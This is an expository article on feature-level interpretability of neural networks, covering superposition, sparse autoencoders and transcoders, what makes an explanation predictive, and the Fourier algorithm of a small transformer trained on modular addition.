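# Predictive tests for feature-level interpretability of neural networks

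## Features, circuits and the methods that find them

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the program performs well on examples. No engineer writes the resulting rules, and inspecting individual weights reveals very little about why a network gives a particular answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what the internal parts of a trained network do. A typical finding is that one unit in an image classifier responds to curved lines, or that one pattern of activity in a language model represents Texas. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve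 some other practical goal.

### One prompt through a language model

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, continues with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how the model produces this answer. Haiku is a transformer, the design behind most large language models, and producing this answer involves all the main parts of a transformer.

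The model first cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, that is, a list of numbers, for each one. It then passes these vectors through a series of layers, each with two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between token positions, so that something about "Dallas" can reach the final word "is", where the model has to produce its answer. The MLP sublayer (for "multi-layer perceptron") then processes each position by itself. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write a layer as two additions. With x for the vector at one position:

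x′ = x + attention(x, vectors at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Since each sublayer only adds to the vector, the vector at any depth equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the sublayers so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream and say that sublayers "read from" it and "write to" it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and here "Austin" scores highest.

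Neurons sit inside the MLP sublayers. A neuron multiplies each number in the incoming vector by a weight, adds up the products and puts the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces any negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that token. "Activation" can also refer to something larger, such as the whole residual-stream vector at one position. The weights are fixed after training, while the activations change with every prompt. Most interpretability work is about activations, and Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers pay little attention to how the weights produce them.

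### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

The obvious way to explain such a network is to find out what each neuron responds to. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried this on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and it worked for some neurons. One family of neurons responded to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each in its own orientation. When the researchers rotated an image, one neuron gradually stopped responding and its neighbor became active. But another neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimized to activate it contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, not a subtle property that cats and cars share.

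Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. They make a computation hard to trace, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Most neurons in language models seem to be polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes neurons with one clean meaning as rare in these models, though researchers were disputing in 2026 how unreadable neurons are.

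Researchers therefore prefer to talk about features. A feature is a property of the input or the computation that someone claims the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers that appears in the activation vector in larger or smaller amounts, and a neuron is the special case in which the pattern has a single nonzero entry. There is no reason to expect single entries of the residual stream to mean anything, because one could transform its coordinates with an invertible linear map, undo the map in the weights that follow, and have a model that behaves identically. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions of a genuine feature and tentatively settle on a property that would reliably have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network.

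Olah and colleagues found a clue to the cause of polysemanticity in the way InceptionV1 handles cars. In one layer a single neuron detects them, by looking for wheels below windows. In the next layer the network spreads its car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs do not turn up in the same place, a later layer can still tell them apart, and the arrangement saves neurons. They called this superposition. In its general form the hypothesis holds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, where the dimensions are the separate numbers in an activation vector. The activation h is then a sum

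h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

in which each f is the strength of a feature on the current input and each w is that feature's direction. With more directions than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so an attempt to read off one feature also picks up a little of the others. The damage stays small if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, since two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

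*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest case of superposition, in which a network stores two independent features in one number. Each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network stores h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that takes the positive part of h as f₁ and the positive part of −h as f₂ is wrong only when both features are present, because they cancel and h is 0. This happens with probability p², so the decoder recovers 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99 percent when p is 0.01. A linear decoder never recovers more than half, however rare the features are.

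Networks also learn such arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features of varying importance into two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so larger spaces have room for far more features.

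Whether superposition explains the polysemantic neurons of real language models is less certain. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over from their toy networks. Neurons can also be polysemantic when a network has enough dimensions to represent every feature separately. Shi and colleagues take two features at right angles, each aligned with one neuron, and rotate the pair by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, although the features are still at right angles. They add that nobody has measured how much each possible cause contributes in a trained model. The tools that researchers built to undo superposition therefore rest on a plausible but unproven assumption.

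### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If a layer holds more features than dimensions, a method for finding them has to return more directions than dimensions, which rules out older techniques such as principal component analysis. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) became the standard alternative. It is a small auxiliary network. A researcher records a great many activations h at one place in the model and trains the SAE to rebuild each of them:

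encoder: z = ReLU(Uh + b)

decoder: ĥ = Dz + c

loss: ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Training sets the numbers in U, b, D and c. The encoder turns h into a much longer list z, whose entries many researchers call latents. Each latent corresponds to one column of D, which is a direction in the model's activation space, and the decoder adds up these directions, weighted by the entries of z. The squared term in the loss is the reconstruction error. The term with λ is the sparsity penalty, a constant times the sum of the latents' activations. It drives most of them to zero, so the SAE must reconstruct each h from a few directions in a large dictionary. Raising λ makes z sparser but worsens reconstruction. The penalty also makes the remaining nonzero activations too small, and some later designs omit it. TopK, for example, keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations.

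This training produces latents without labels. A researcher or another language model then labels each latent according to what the passages that activate it most have in common. The label does not show that the model itself uses a corresponding feature, and Sharkey and colleagues treat such labels as hypotheses until somebody has tested them. This caution is justified because the latents depend on the researcher's choices, including the size of the dictionary and the training text. One dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which Shi and colleagues report roughly 12 million were in use, but neither number is a count of the model's features. SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts had them.

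A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder architecture as an SAE, but it imitates a step of computation instead of reconstructing an activation. It receives the input x of an MLP sublayer and is trained to produce that sublayer's output, with loss ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁. Dunefsky and colleagues explain the advantage with a feature for Polish last names. An experiment on one input might show that this feature helps activate some feature after the MLP, but not whether English last names would do the same or whether Polish names sometimes fail to. With transcoders in different layers, an earlier latent's direct contribution to a later one is its activation on the current input times the dot product of its decoder direction with the later latent's encoder direction. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. This analysis describes the model only to the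 extent that the transcoders copy the MLPs accurately.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. When they replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer language model with the transcoder, the altered model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. To study a particular prompt, they added correction terms that exactly make up the difference between the transcoder's outputs and those of the MLPs, and they held the attention patterns fixed.

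### Probes, circuits, graphs and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on a network's activations to detect a property chosen in advance, such as whether a passage is in French. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not whether the network uses that information.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task. The parts may be neurons, latents or attention heads (the units that make up an attention sublayer). Researchers disagree about how well proposed circuits survive testing.

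An attribution graph maps the steps a transcoder-based copy of a model takes from one prompt to one output. Its nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the candidate outputs and the correction terms. Each arrow's value is the activation of its source multiplied by the weight that connects the source to the target.

Because the graph describes a copy, researchers change something inside the original model and observe the result. Ablation sets a part's activation to zero or to its average, so the part no longer carries information about the input. Activation patching takes an activation from the model's run on one input and inserts it into the run on another. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, or amplifies it, to push the output toward what that direction represents.

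For the Dallas prompt, the attribution graph of Lindsey and colleagues contains a path from "Dallas" to a group of Texas features, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also contains a direct path from "Dallas" to the answer. To test the path through Texas, they set the Dallas features to a negative multiple of their usual value, a stronger intervention than ablation. The Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Next they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found with a parallel prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". They had grouped and labeled the features before measuring any of these effects, so they did not fit their explanation to the results. However, they chose their published cases from among the successes, and they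 estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Large networks and small ones

Even in a successful case like this one, the graph covers a small part of what the model computes. Feature-level work on large trained networks generally produces a dictionary with millions of latents, labels for some of them, and partial accounts of single prompts. Researchers can explain small networks more completely. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. It used a strategy built on Fourier transforms, which express numbers through waves, rather than carrying digits as a person might. Researchers understood this only after studying the trained network. When they know the algorithm used by a whole network, or by a small enough circuit, they can derive mathematically what it will do.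 They have no such algorithm for a model like Haiku, so their predictions have to rely on the labels.

Some of the evidence for those labels is that people agree they can see a pattern. Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs on Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, by looking at the passages that most activated 50 latents of each kind, without knowing which method had produced which latent. They judged 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents interpretable. This is a fair way to compare two methods, but it didn't require anyone to predict what a latent would do on a passage they had not yet seen. Olah and colleagues had already proposed a more demanding test in 2020, when they wrote that a person who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changes if its weights change. Labels can be tested in the same way. If a latent deserves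 the name "Texas", the name should help us predict how the latent responds to sentences that weren't used to choose the name, and what answer the model will give when the latent is set to zero.

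## What separates a predictive model from a description

A label such as "Texas" is only a description of the latent until it has passed tests like these, at which point it becomes part of a predictive model of the network. Researchers say they have "explained" a feature whether or not its label has passed them.

### Five conditions

An explanation's fitting data is all the data used to find, choose and word it. For a latent, this includes the text the SAE was trained on, the passages the labeler read, and the results of any interventions the researcher tried before settling on a label. Data used to reject an explanation also counts. A researcher who writes three labels and keeps the one that does best on 50 further passages has used those passages for fitting, even though none of the labels was based on them.

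An explanation amounts to a predictive model of a network if it meets five conditions:

1. The researcher settles the explanation, and the rule for deriving forecasts from it, before seeing the outcomes.
2. The outcomes do not belong to the fitting data.
3. The forecasts could have failed, because some possible outcomes contradict them.
4. The forecasts beat a baseline, that is, a simpler predictor, which often has no access to the network's internals.
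5. The forecasts also beat a null model. When the researcher applies the same method to a case with nothing learned to explain, such as a randomly initialized network, the resulting explanations do worse.

An explanation needs to specify which inputs its label covers before anyone looks at the activations. The label "French text" doesn't specify whether a French quotation in an English article counts, and a researcher who decides this afterward can make the label fit almost any result. Some labels, such as "something to do with language," are too vague to fail because they are compatible with nearly everything a latent in a language model might do.

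Comparing an explanation with a baseline shows whether it adds anything to what an outsider could have forecast without it, while comparing it with a null model shows whether the method produces successful-looking explanations regardless of what the network has learned. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, that automatically written labels can get high scores even on random structure.

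The word "prediction" causes some confusion because it has two meanings. In machine learning, it refers to any output of a model, such as the next token. In science, it refers to a testable expectation that follows from a theory, and whose success or failure counts for or against that theory. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, insist on the scientific sense when they call for predictive interpretability research, in which the researcher forecasts what the network will do.

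### One label and four kinds of forecast

Suppose a researcher reads the 20 passages that most strongly activate a latent in an SAE trained on a general collection of web pages, and labels the latent "French text" without checking anything else. At least four kinds of outcome could test that label.

The simplest forecast is that, on new pages from the same collection, the latent will be active on French and inactive on everything else. This forecast fails if the latent responds to Romance languages in general, or only to French recipes like those in the 20 passages. Raw accuracy is a poor measure of success because, if the latent is inactive on 98 percent of pages, a forecaster who always says "inactive" is right 98 percent of the time. A better baseline is a rule that predicts activity wherever one common French word appears. If this rule predicts the latent's activity better than the label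 does, the latent probably detects the word and not the language.

The label describes only when the latent is active, so to predict the effect of an intervention, the researcher has to add a claim about what the model does with the latent. If the model uses it to keep track of the language, setting it to zero in the middle of a French sentence should make French words less likely to follow, and the model's arithmetic should not get worse. A fair test would also zero other latents that are equally active on the same sentence, because almost any damage to the model might disturb the output.

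With OOD inputs, the researcher tests the label on texts from outside the population it was based on. Ordinary web pages contain very little sixteenth-century verse and hardly any French written in the Greek alphabet. Writing French in Greek letters keeps the language but removes nearly every familiar string of letters. Whether the latent should be active on such text depends on whether "French text" meant the language or its usual spelling, and the researcher could not have determined that from the 20 passages.

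The researcher can also forecast the effects of changes in training, or what other networks will learn. If engineers train the model further on English alone, the researcher might forecast how much less activity French passages will produce along the latent's direction. Another forecast might be that a second model, trained from scratch on the same pages, will develop a similar direction, but that a model trained without the French pages will not. Such forecasts require some theory of when networks learn features, which a label doesn't contain. The amount of French in the training data is a natural baseline, since it already gives a fair idea of how well a model will handle the language.

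This division into four is a convenient way to sort evidence, not an established taxonomy or a ranking of the tests. One experiment can belong to two kinds, such as ablating the latent on sixteenth-century verse. An explanation can also succeed on one kind of test and fail on another. For example, predictions based on the label might be poor for activity on old verse but correct for ablation on ordinary pages. A claim that an explanation "predicts the model's behavior" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which outcomes the explanation predicts.

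### Scoring a forecast

How much a forecast's accuracy shows depends on what it is compared with. In an invented example, a researcher gives a model 100 prompts that leave the language of the reply open, such as English questions about a French poem. The researcher uses the activation of the "French text" latent on each prompt to predict whether the model will reply in French, and is right about 84 of them. The model replies in French to only 20 prompts, so always guessing "not French" would be right for 80. A reader who sees only the prompts, not the model's internals, gets 86 right.

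A simple way to express the gain over a baseline is to divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

gain = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

The explanation's gain over the constant guess is (84 − 80)/(100 − 80) = 0.20, so it removes a fifth of the errors that constant guessing leaves. Its gain over a reader who forecasts without it is (84 − 86)/(100 − 86), or about −0.14. Whether 84 correct forecasts show that the explanation helps therefore depends on the baseline.

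With so few prompts, even the positive gain could be due to chance. Suppose the researcher forecast a French reply 12 times and was right 8 times. The explanation and the constant guess differ only in these 12 cases, and 12 coin tosses give at least 8 heads about 19 percent of the time. With 1,000 prompts and the same proportions, the researcher would be right 80 times out of 120, and coin tosses would give at least that many heads less than once in a thousand attempts.

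A negative gain over the reader does not show that the label is wrong, either. The reader may know things about the prompts that the latent does not encode, and vice versa. If giving the reader the latent's activations as well raised the score from 86 to 90, the explanation would have added information that the prompts alone did not supply. The null model also needs a check. The researcher could pick and label a latent from a randomly initialized copy of the network in the same way, and use it to forecast the same replies. If that also gave 84 correct forecasts, the score would come from the words in the prompts rather than from anything the network had learned.

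### Why the order of fitting and checking matters

The explanation and the 100 replies are the same whether the researcher read the replies before or after settling on the explanation, so it is not obvious why the order should affect how strongly the replies support it. Philosophers of science call a theory's fit with facts already verified when it was constructed "accommodation", and they have argued for almost two centuries about whether prediction counts for more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) begins its history with William Whewell, who held that a theory cannot predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were suited to impress "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later offered an explanation of Whewell's intuition. People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some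 other reason to believe it, and Keynes thought the extra support comes from that reason, not from the timing.

The date a fact became known is a poor criterion for whether it can test a theory. Long before Copernicus put the sun at the center, astronomers knew that planets sometimes appear to stop and move backwards. His theory explained this without a special assumption, because an observer on a moving earth sees it whenever one planet overtakes the other. Elie Zahar, and later John Worrall, therefore asked whether the theorist had used a fact to build the theory, rather than when the fact became known. Facts that the theorist did not use are "use-novel". On this view, a researcher may test a label on activations recorded years ago, provided they played no part in finding or wording it. The historical case for giving new facts special status is also weaker than its favorite example suggests.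 Dmitri Mendeleev used his periodic law to forecast three unknown elements, but Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, found little support for the standard story about these successes.

Some philosophers have gone further and denied that a theory gains any support from the facts its author built it to fit. Ronald Giere argued that such facts could not have refuted the theory. Colin Howson's counterexample is an urn that holds black and white tickets in unknown proportion. Suppose someone draws 1,000 tickets, putting each back, and 300 are black. The hypothesis that about 30 percent of the tickets are black is based on these draws, and they support it so well that we don't need another 1,000 draws to believe it.

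The urn example is harmless because the hypothesis has only one adjustable number and the sampling procedure is well understood. An explanation with many adjustable parts can fit the accidents of a sample along with its regularities, which is called overfitting. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is defective only when it includes no safeguard against overfitting. If they are right, the order of hypothesis and data matters as evidence about the risk of overfitting, and someone who accommodates data carefully can do as well as someone who predicts it. Other philosophers doubt that a successful prediction is good evidence that a theorist has avoided overfitting.

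A search through SAE latents carries a high risk of finding one that fits a concept only by chance. Suppose a million latents have nothing to do with French, and each is active on a random half of all passages. Given 20 passages, some of them French, the chance that a particular latent is active on exactly the French ones is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The researcher should therefore expect to find about one perfect "French" latent. On 20 new passages, its activity will match whether the passage is French in about ten cases. Real latents are mostly inactive and are not independent of one another, so this calculation is only an illustration, but a dictionary of 34 million latents offers many chances for a false match.

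In a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results in advance, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. Both have stated the same sequence, yet most people trust the second person much more about the last toss. The 99 successes are evidence that this person has some reliable method, while anyone can recite what they have just seen. Philosophers use the term weak predictivism for the view that successful prediction matters because it is evidence of something else, in this case a good method. *State of the field*, a survey article on novel prediction, describes a scientist who pretends to have predicted a result that she had only accommodated. Weak predictivism explains why this is troubling, since the audience believes that her method has passed a test and she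 therefore claims more support than she has.

A standing objection to use-novelty is that it makes the strength of evidence depend on a theorist's private thoughts and intentions. The objection has little practical force in interpretability, because researchers can easily collect new outcomes instead of reconstructing what the theorist had in mind. An astronomer may wait decades for a new kind of observation, but a researcher with access to a network can run it on another thousand passages the same afternoon. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that experiments on networks are perfectly reproducible and measurements are exact.

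In their companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, put the distinction into symbols. The accuracy of an explanation E is P(x_T | E), the probability that it gives to the data it was built on. Its fruitfulness is P(x_I | E), the probability that it gives to data nobody had access to when making it. They also want explanations to be "hard to vary", an idea of the physicist David Deutsch, and define this as being at a local maximum of

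hv(E) = log P(x_T | E) − k(E)

where k(E) measures complexity. A small change to such an explanation cannot improve its fit by more than it adds in complexity. Relabeling the latent "French text, except recipes and train timetables" might improve the fit to the known passages, but the exceptions make the label longer, and it is only worth having if the improvement outweighs them. This acts as a guard against overfitting of the kind Hitchcock and Sober have in mind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think SAE explanations often lack it, because researchers can enlarge the dictionary or let more latents be active without a clear justification.

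### Claims that go beyond the evidence

If forecasts have to be able to fail, researchers have to say what result would count as failure. Karl Popper made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory, and Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos applied it to neural networks in *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020). According to Lee and colleagues, Leavitt and Morcos argue that parts of the field put building intuition ahead of testable hypotheses. Pictures of what activates a unit, or heatmaps of the words an attention head draws on, can help researchers think about a model without committing them to any claim that an experiment could refute. Lee and colleagues consider causal work on mechanisms an improvement, but still only weakly to moderately falsifiable.

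They also ask that interpretability claims be predictive and that they be reproducible, which for them includes holding up when the input changes. They rate four families of methods as follows. Concept bottleneck models, the only family not yet introduced, are networks trained to base their decisions on concepts that experts have named.

| Method family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
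|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three standards. These judgments are broad, and a single study can do better or worse than its family. For example, a researcher who trains a probe and states in advance both how it will perform on a new population of texts and what result would count as failure has done more than the "maybe" suggests.

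Lee and colleagues also describe a hypothetical explanation that is reproducible but ambiguous. A model translating English into Spanish has to choose a grammatical gender for "the doctor", and one neuron makes it choose the masculine form. In the training text, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher could say that the neuron detects doctors, which would make the model biased, or that it detects men, which would not. Both readings fit the whole training distribution, so further testing on similar sentences cannot separate them. They differ only on sentences about a female doctor or a male nurse, so the researcher needs out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs to find out what the explanation means.

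Interpretability claims can also overreach about cause and effect. Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims using the three rungs of Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the next one up. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. The lowest rung covers associations, such as certain activations occurring together with refusal. The second covers interventions, such as replacing those activations and finding that the model refuses more or less often over a set of prompts. The third covers counterfactuals about single cases, such as which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that tricked it into complying.

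By this standard, a label that correctly predicts when a latent activates on new text remains an association, however many or unfamiliar the passages, and does not yet establish the latent's effects. In a pilot study of 50 papers on the internals of models, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims, recording which rung the method reached and which rung the wording suggested. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. Joshi and colleagues blame the field's immature vocabulary rather than unreliable findings, but readers who take the verbs literally will still overestimate what the evidence supports.

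Even an intervention can mislead, because a part can matter to a behavior without having the role its label suggests. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, by Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), takes an example from neuroscience. When experimenters temporarily silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers. The sudden breakdown reflects both whatever the region itself does and the disturbance in other regions that receive its signals. Similarly, after a researcher ablates an attention head in a language model, later parts of the model can partly compensate, to a degree that varies with the input.

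Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state what operation a part performs and use it to predict where and when an intervention should have an effect, which quantities should change, and which should stay the same. For a latent labeled "French text", "ablation will change the output" is a very weak prediction. "Ablation will make French words less likely from the next token on and leave the topic of the sentence unchanged" rules out many more outcomes. Even if this prediction succeeds, other explanations may fit the result equally well.

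### The case for description

Description is still valuable without prediction. *Zoom In* defends it by comparing interpretability with the early natural sciences, noting that the discovery of cells was a qualitative result. The first people to draw cells under a microscope had no theory of them, but later biologists could not have built one without knowing that cells existed. Careful description can also disprove a general belief without predicting anything. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars, which is enough to refute the idea that every neuron has a single meaning.

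Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that sciences begin with description, but they worry that the field will stop there. They compare a researcher who counts and sorts all the features in a model to a biologist who names every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how they evolved or interact. They propose looking for general principles of neural networks and for explanations that cover several behaviors at once. They also praise compact proofs, a method that converts an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about the model's performance. A better explanation gives a tighter guarantee or a shorter proof, but nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

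Other critics are concerned less with missing theory than with missing results. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, report mounting concern that a fast-growing field has had little practical effect. They cite a citation study which found that other researchers mostly credit interpretability papers with ideas, and seldom with changing how they train, design or evaluate models. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 percent of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who complained that the work was not actionable enough. That figure is hard to interpret, since the workshop had announced usefulness as its theme and most papers drew no such complaint. More seriously, Orgad and colleagues accuse researchers of "grading on a curve" by comparing their methods with one another and not with prompting or ordinary fine-tuning.

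Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability by whether its findings lead people to make decisions, outside interpretability itself, that they would not otherwise have made. This overlaps with the demand for predictive models, notably in the insistence on baselines without access to internals, but the two demands differ. An engineer may find by trial and error that adding some direction makes a model more polite, and put this to good use without being able to forecast when it will fail. Somebody else might correctly forecast every activation of the "French text" latent and have no use for the knowledge. Orgad and colleagues also leave room for work without an application, citing David Bau, who defended curiosity-driven research in 2025 on the ground that nobody can yet tell which techniques will turn out to be useful.

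In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues took the practical line further by proposing that researchers choose measurable tasks that stand in for an ultimate goal and judge methods by success on those tasks. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a stand-in task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the task but fail the goal. Their example is a probe built on SAE latents that stops working when the population of inputs changes. Pragmatists and theorists both need to know whether a result will hold on untried cases, which a collection of past successes doesn't establish.

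### Accurate forecasts without a mechanism

A last objection is that an explanation may pass every test and still contain nothing true about how the network works. The reader in the scoring example got 86 of 100 replies right without knowing anything about the model's internals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare such a forecaster to an oracle, whom people can believe because of a good track record but who gives no reasons. A second copy of the network would be an even better oracle, since it would forecast every output and the result of every intervention, but its owner would understand the network no better than before.

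Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed in 2017 that interventions can also mislead. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated chip that ran three old video games, including *Donkey Kong*. They disabled its transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped only one of the games from starting. But the transistors carry out simple general operations, such as steps in addition, which the three games happen to need in different ways. Calling one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would therefore be misleading, even though the label correctly predicts that disabling it again will stop the game again. The label doesn't help predict whether disabling the transistor would stop a fourth game, while an engineer who knows what the transistor does could at least work that out. Testing a prediction about a new program would have exposed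 this problem, which repeating the same ablation could not do.

A wrong account of a mechanism can still predict a network's outputs on new cases. For example, one could explain the small transformer that learned clock arithmetic by saying that it adds the numbers by carrying digits and then takes the remainder. This account predicts every correct answer the network gives, on any pair of numbers, even though the network actually uses waves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement on outputs "behavioral faithfulness" and reserve "explanatory faithfulness" for an account whose intermediate steps closely match the network's activations layer by layer. The two accounts of the arithmetic predict the same answers but different activations, so a researcher has to forecast the activations to find out which is right.

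## Small networks and circuits whose algorithm has been written out

The best-known network whose algorithm researchers have recovered and written down is a small transformer that does clock arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30 percent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and its dimensions imply about 226,000 weights.

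### Addition as rotation

On a clock with 113 hours, adding b to a moves the hand b hours forward from a. The count restarts at 0 when the hand passes the top, which gives the remainder after division by 113. The cosine and sine of the hand's angle specify its position. Let w = 2πk/113, so that the number a corresponds to the angle wa. The whole number k is the frequency, the number of times the hand goes around as a runs through all 113 values.

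The network's embedding turns the two inputs into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention and MLP sublayers then combine them according to two school identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For each possible answer c, the output weights contain cos(wc) and sin(wc), and a third identity gives

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

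The right-hand side is a weighted sum of two numbers that the network has already computed, so this last step needs only a matrix multiplication. The network does all this at several frequencies and adds the results:

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where each αₖ is a positive constant. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. Since 113 is prime, this happens only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, and therefore only for the correct answer.

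A clock with 7 hours is small enough to check by hand. For a = 3 and b = 5, the sum is 8 and the correct answer is 1. With c = 1, a + b − c = 7, so every cosine is cos(2πk) = 1. The full set of scores, with every αₖ equal to 1, is:

| c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
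| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

The table also shows why the network uses more than one frequency. With k = 1 alone, two wrong answers score 0.62, and on a clock with 113 hours the best wrong answers would score 0.998. Waves of different frequencies all peak together only at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

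Nanda and colleagues found that their main network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A sum of waves at these frequencies, with five fitted coefficients, accounts for 95 percent of the variance in the network's 1.4 million output scores (113 for each of the 12,769 addition problems). For 433 of the network's 512 neurons, a short formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency explains over 85 percent of the variance in activation. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons' activations with the formulas' values, accuracy did not change and the loss rose by 3 percent. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer, so lower is better.

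They also deleted frequencies from the output scores. Deleting any of the five raised the loss substantially, while deleting any other frequency did not raise it. This is only weak evidence for the algorithm, because the five are the largest components of the output, and removing those would raise the loss of almost any network. Stronger evidence is that the loss fell by 70 percent when they deleted everything except the five. If the network had also depended on some other mechanism, the loss should have risen.

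The neuron formulas are also evidence against the alternative explanation at the end of the previous section, that the network carries digits. They do not test the algorithm on new inputs, because the analysis covered all 12,769 possible sums. A test on new outcomes has to use interventions, earlier stages of training or other networks.

### Progress before the jump in accuracy

This network soon answers every training question correctly but still fails most of the test questions. Then, after around 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rises to nearly 100 percent, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Accuracy alone would suggest that the network learned nothing useful for thousands of passes and then suddenly learned addition.

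Nanda and colleagues used the algorithm to check this impression by computing two quantities at earlier stages of training. Restricted loss is the loss when the output scores keep only the waves in a + b at the finished network's five frequencies. It falls as the wave algorithm starts to work, even if other parts of the network still cause wrong answers. Excluded loss is the loss on the training questions when only those five frequencies are removed. It is low when the network has memorized its training answers, because it then hardly depends on those frequencies, and it rises as the network comes to depend on the wave algorithm.

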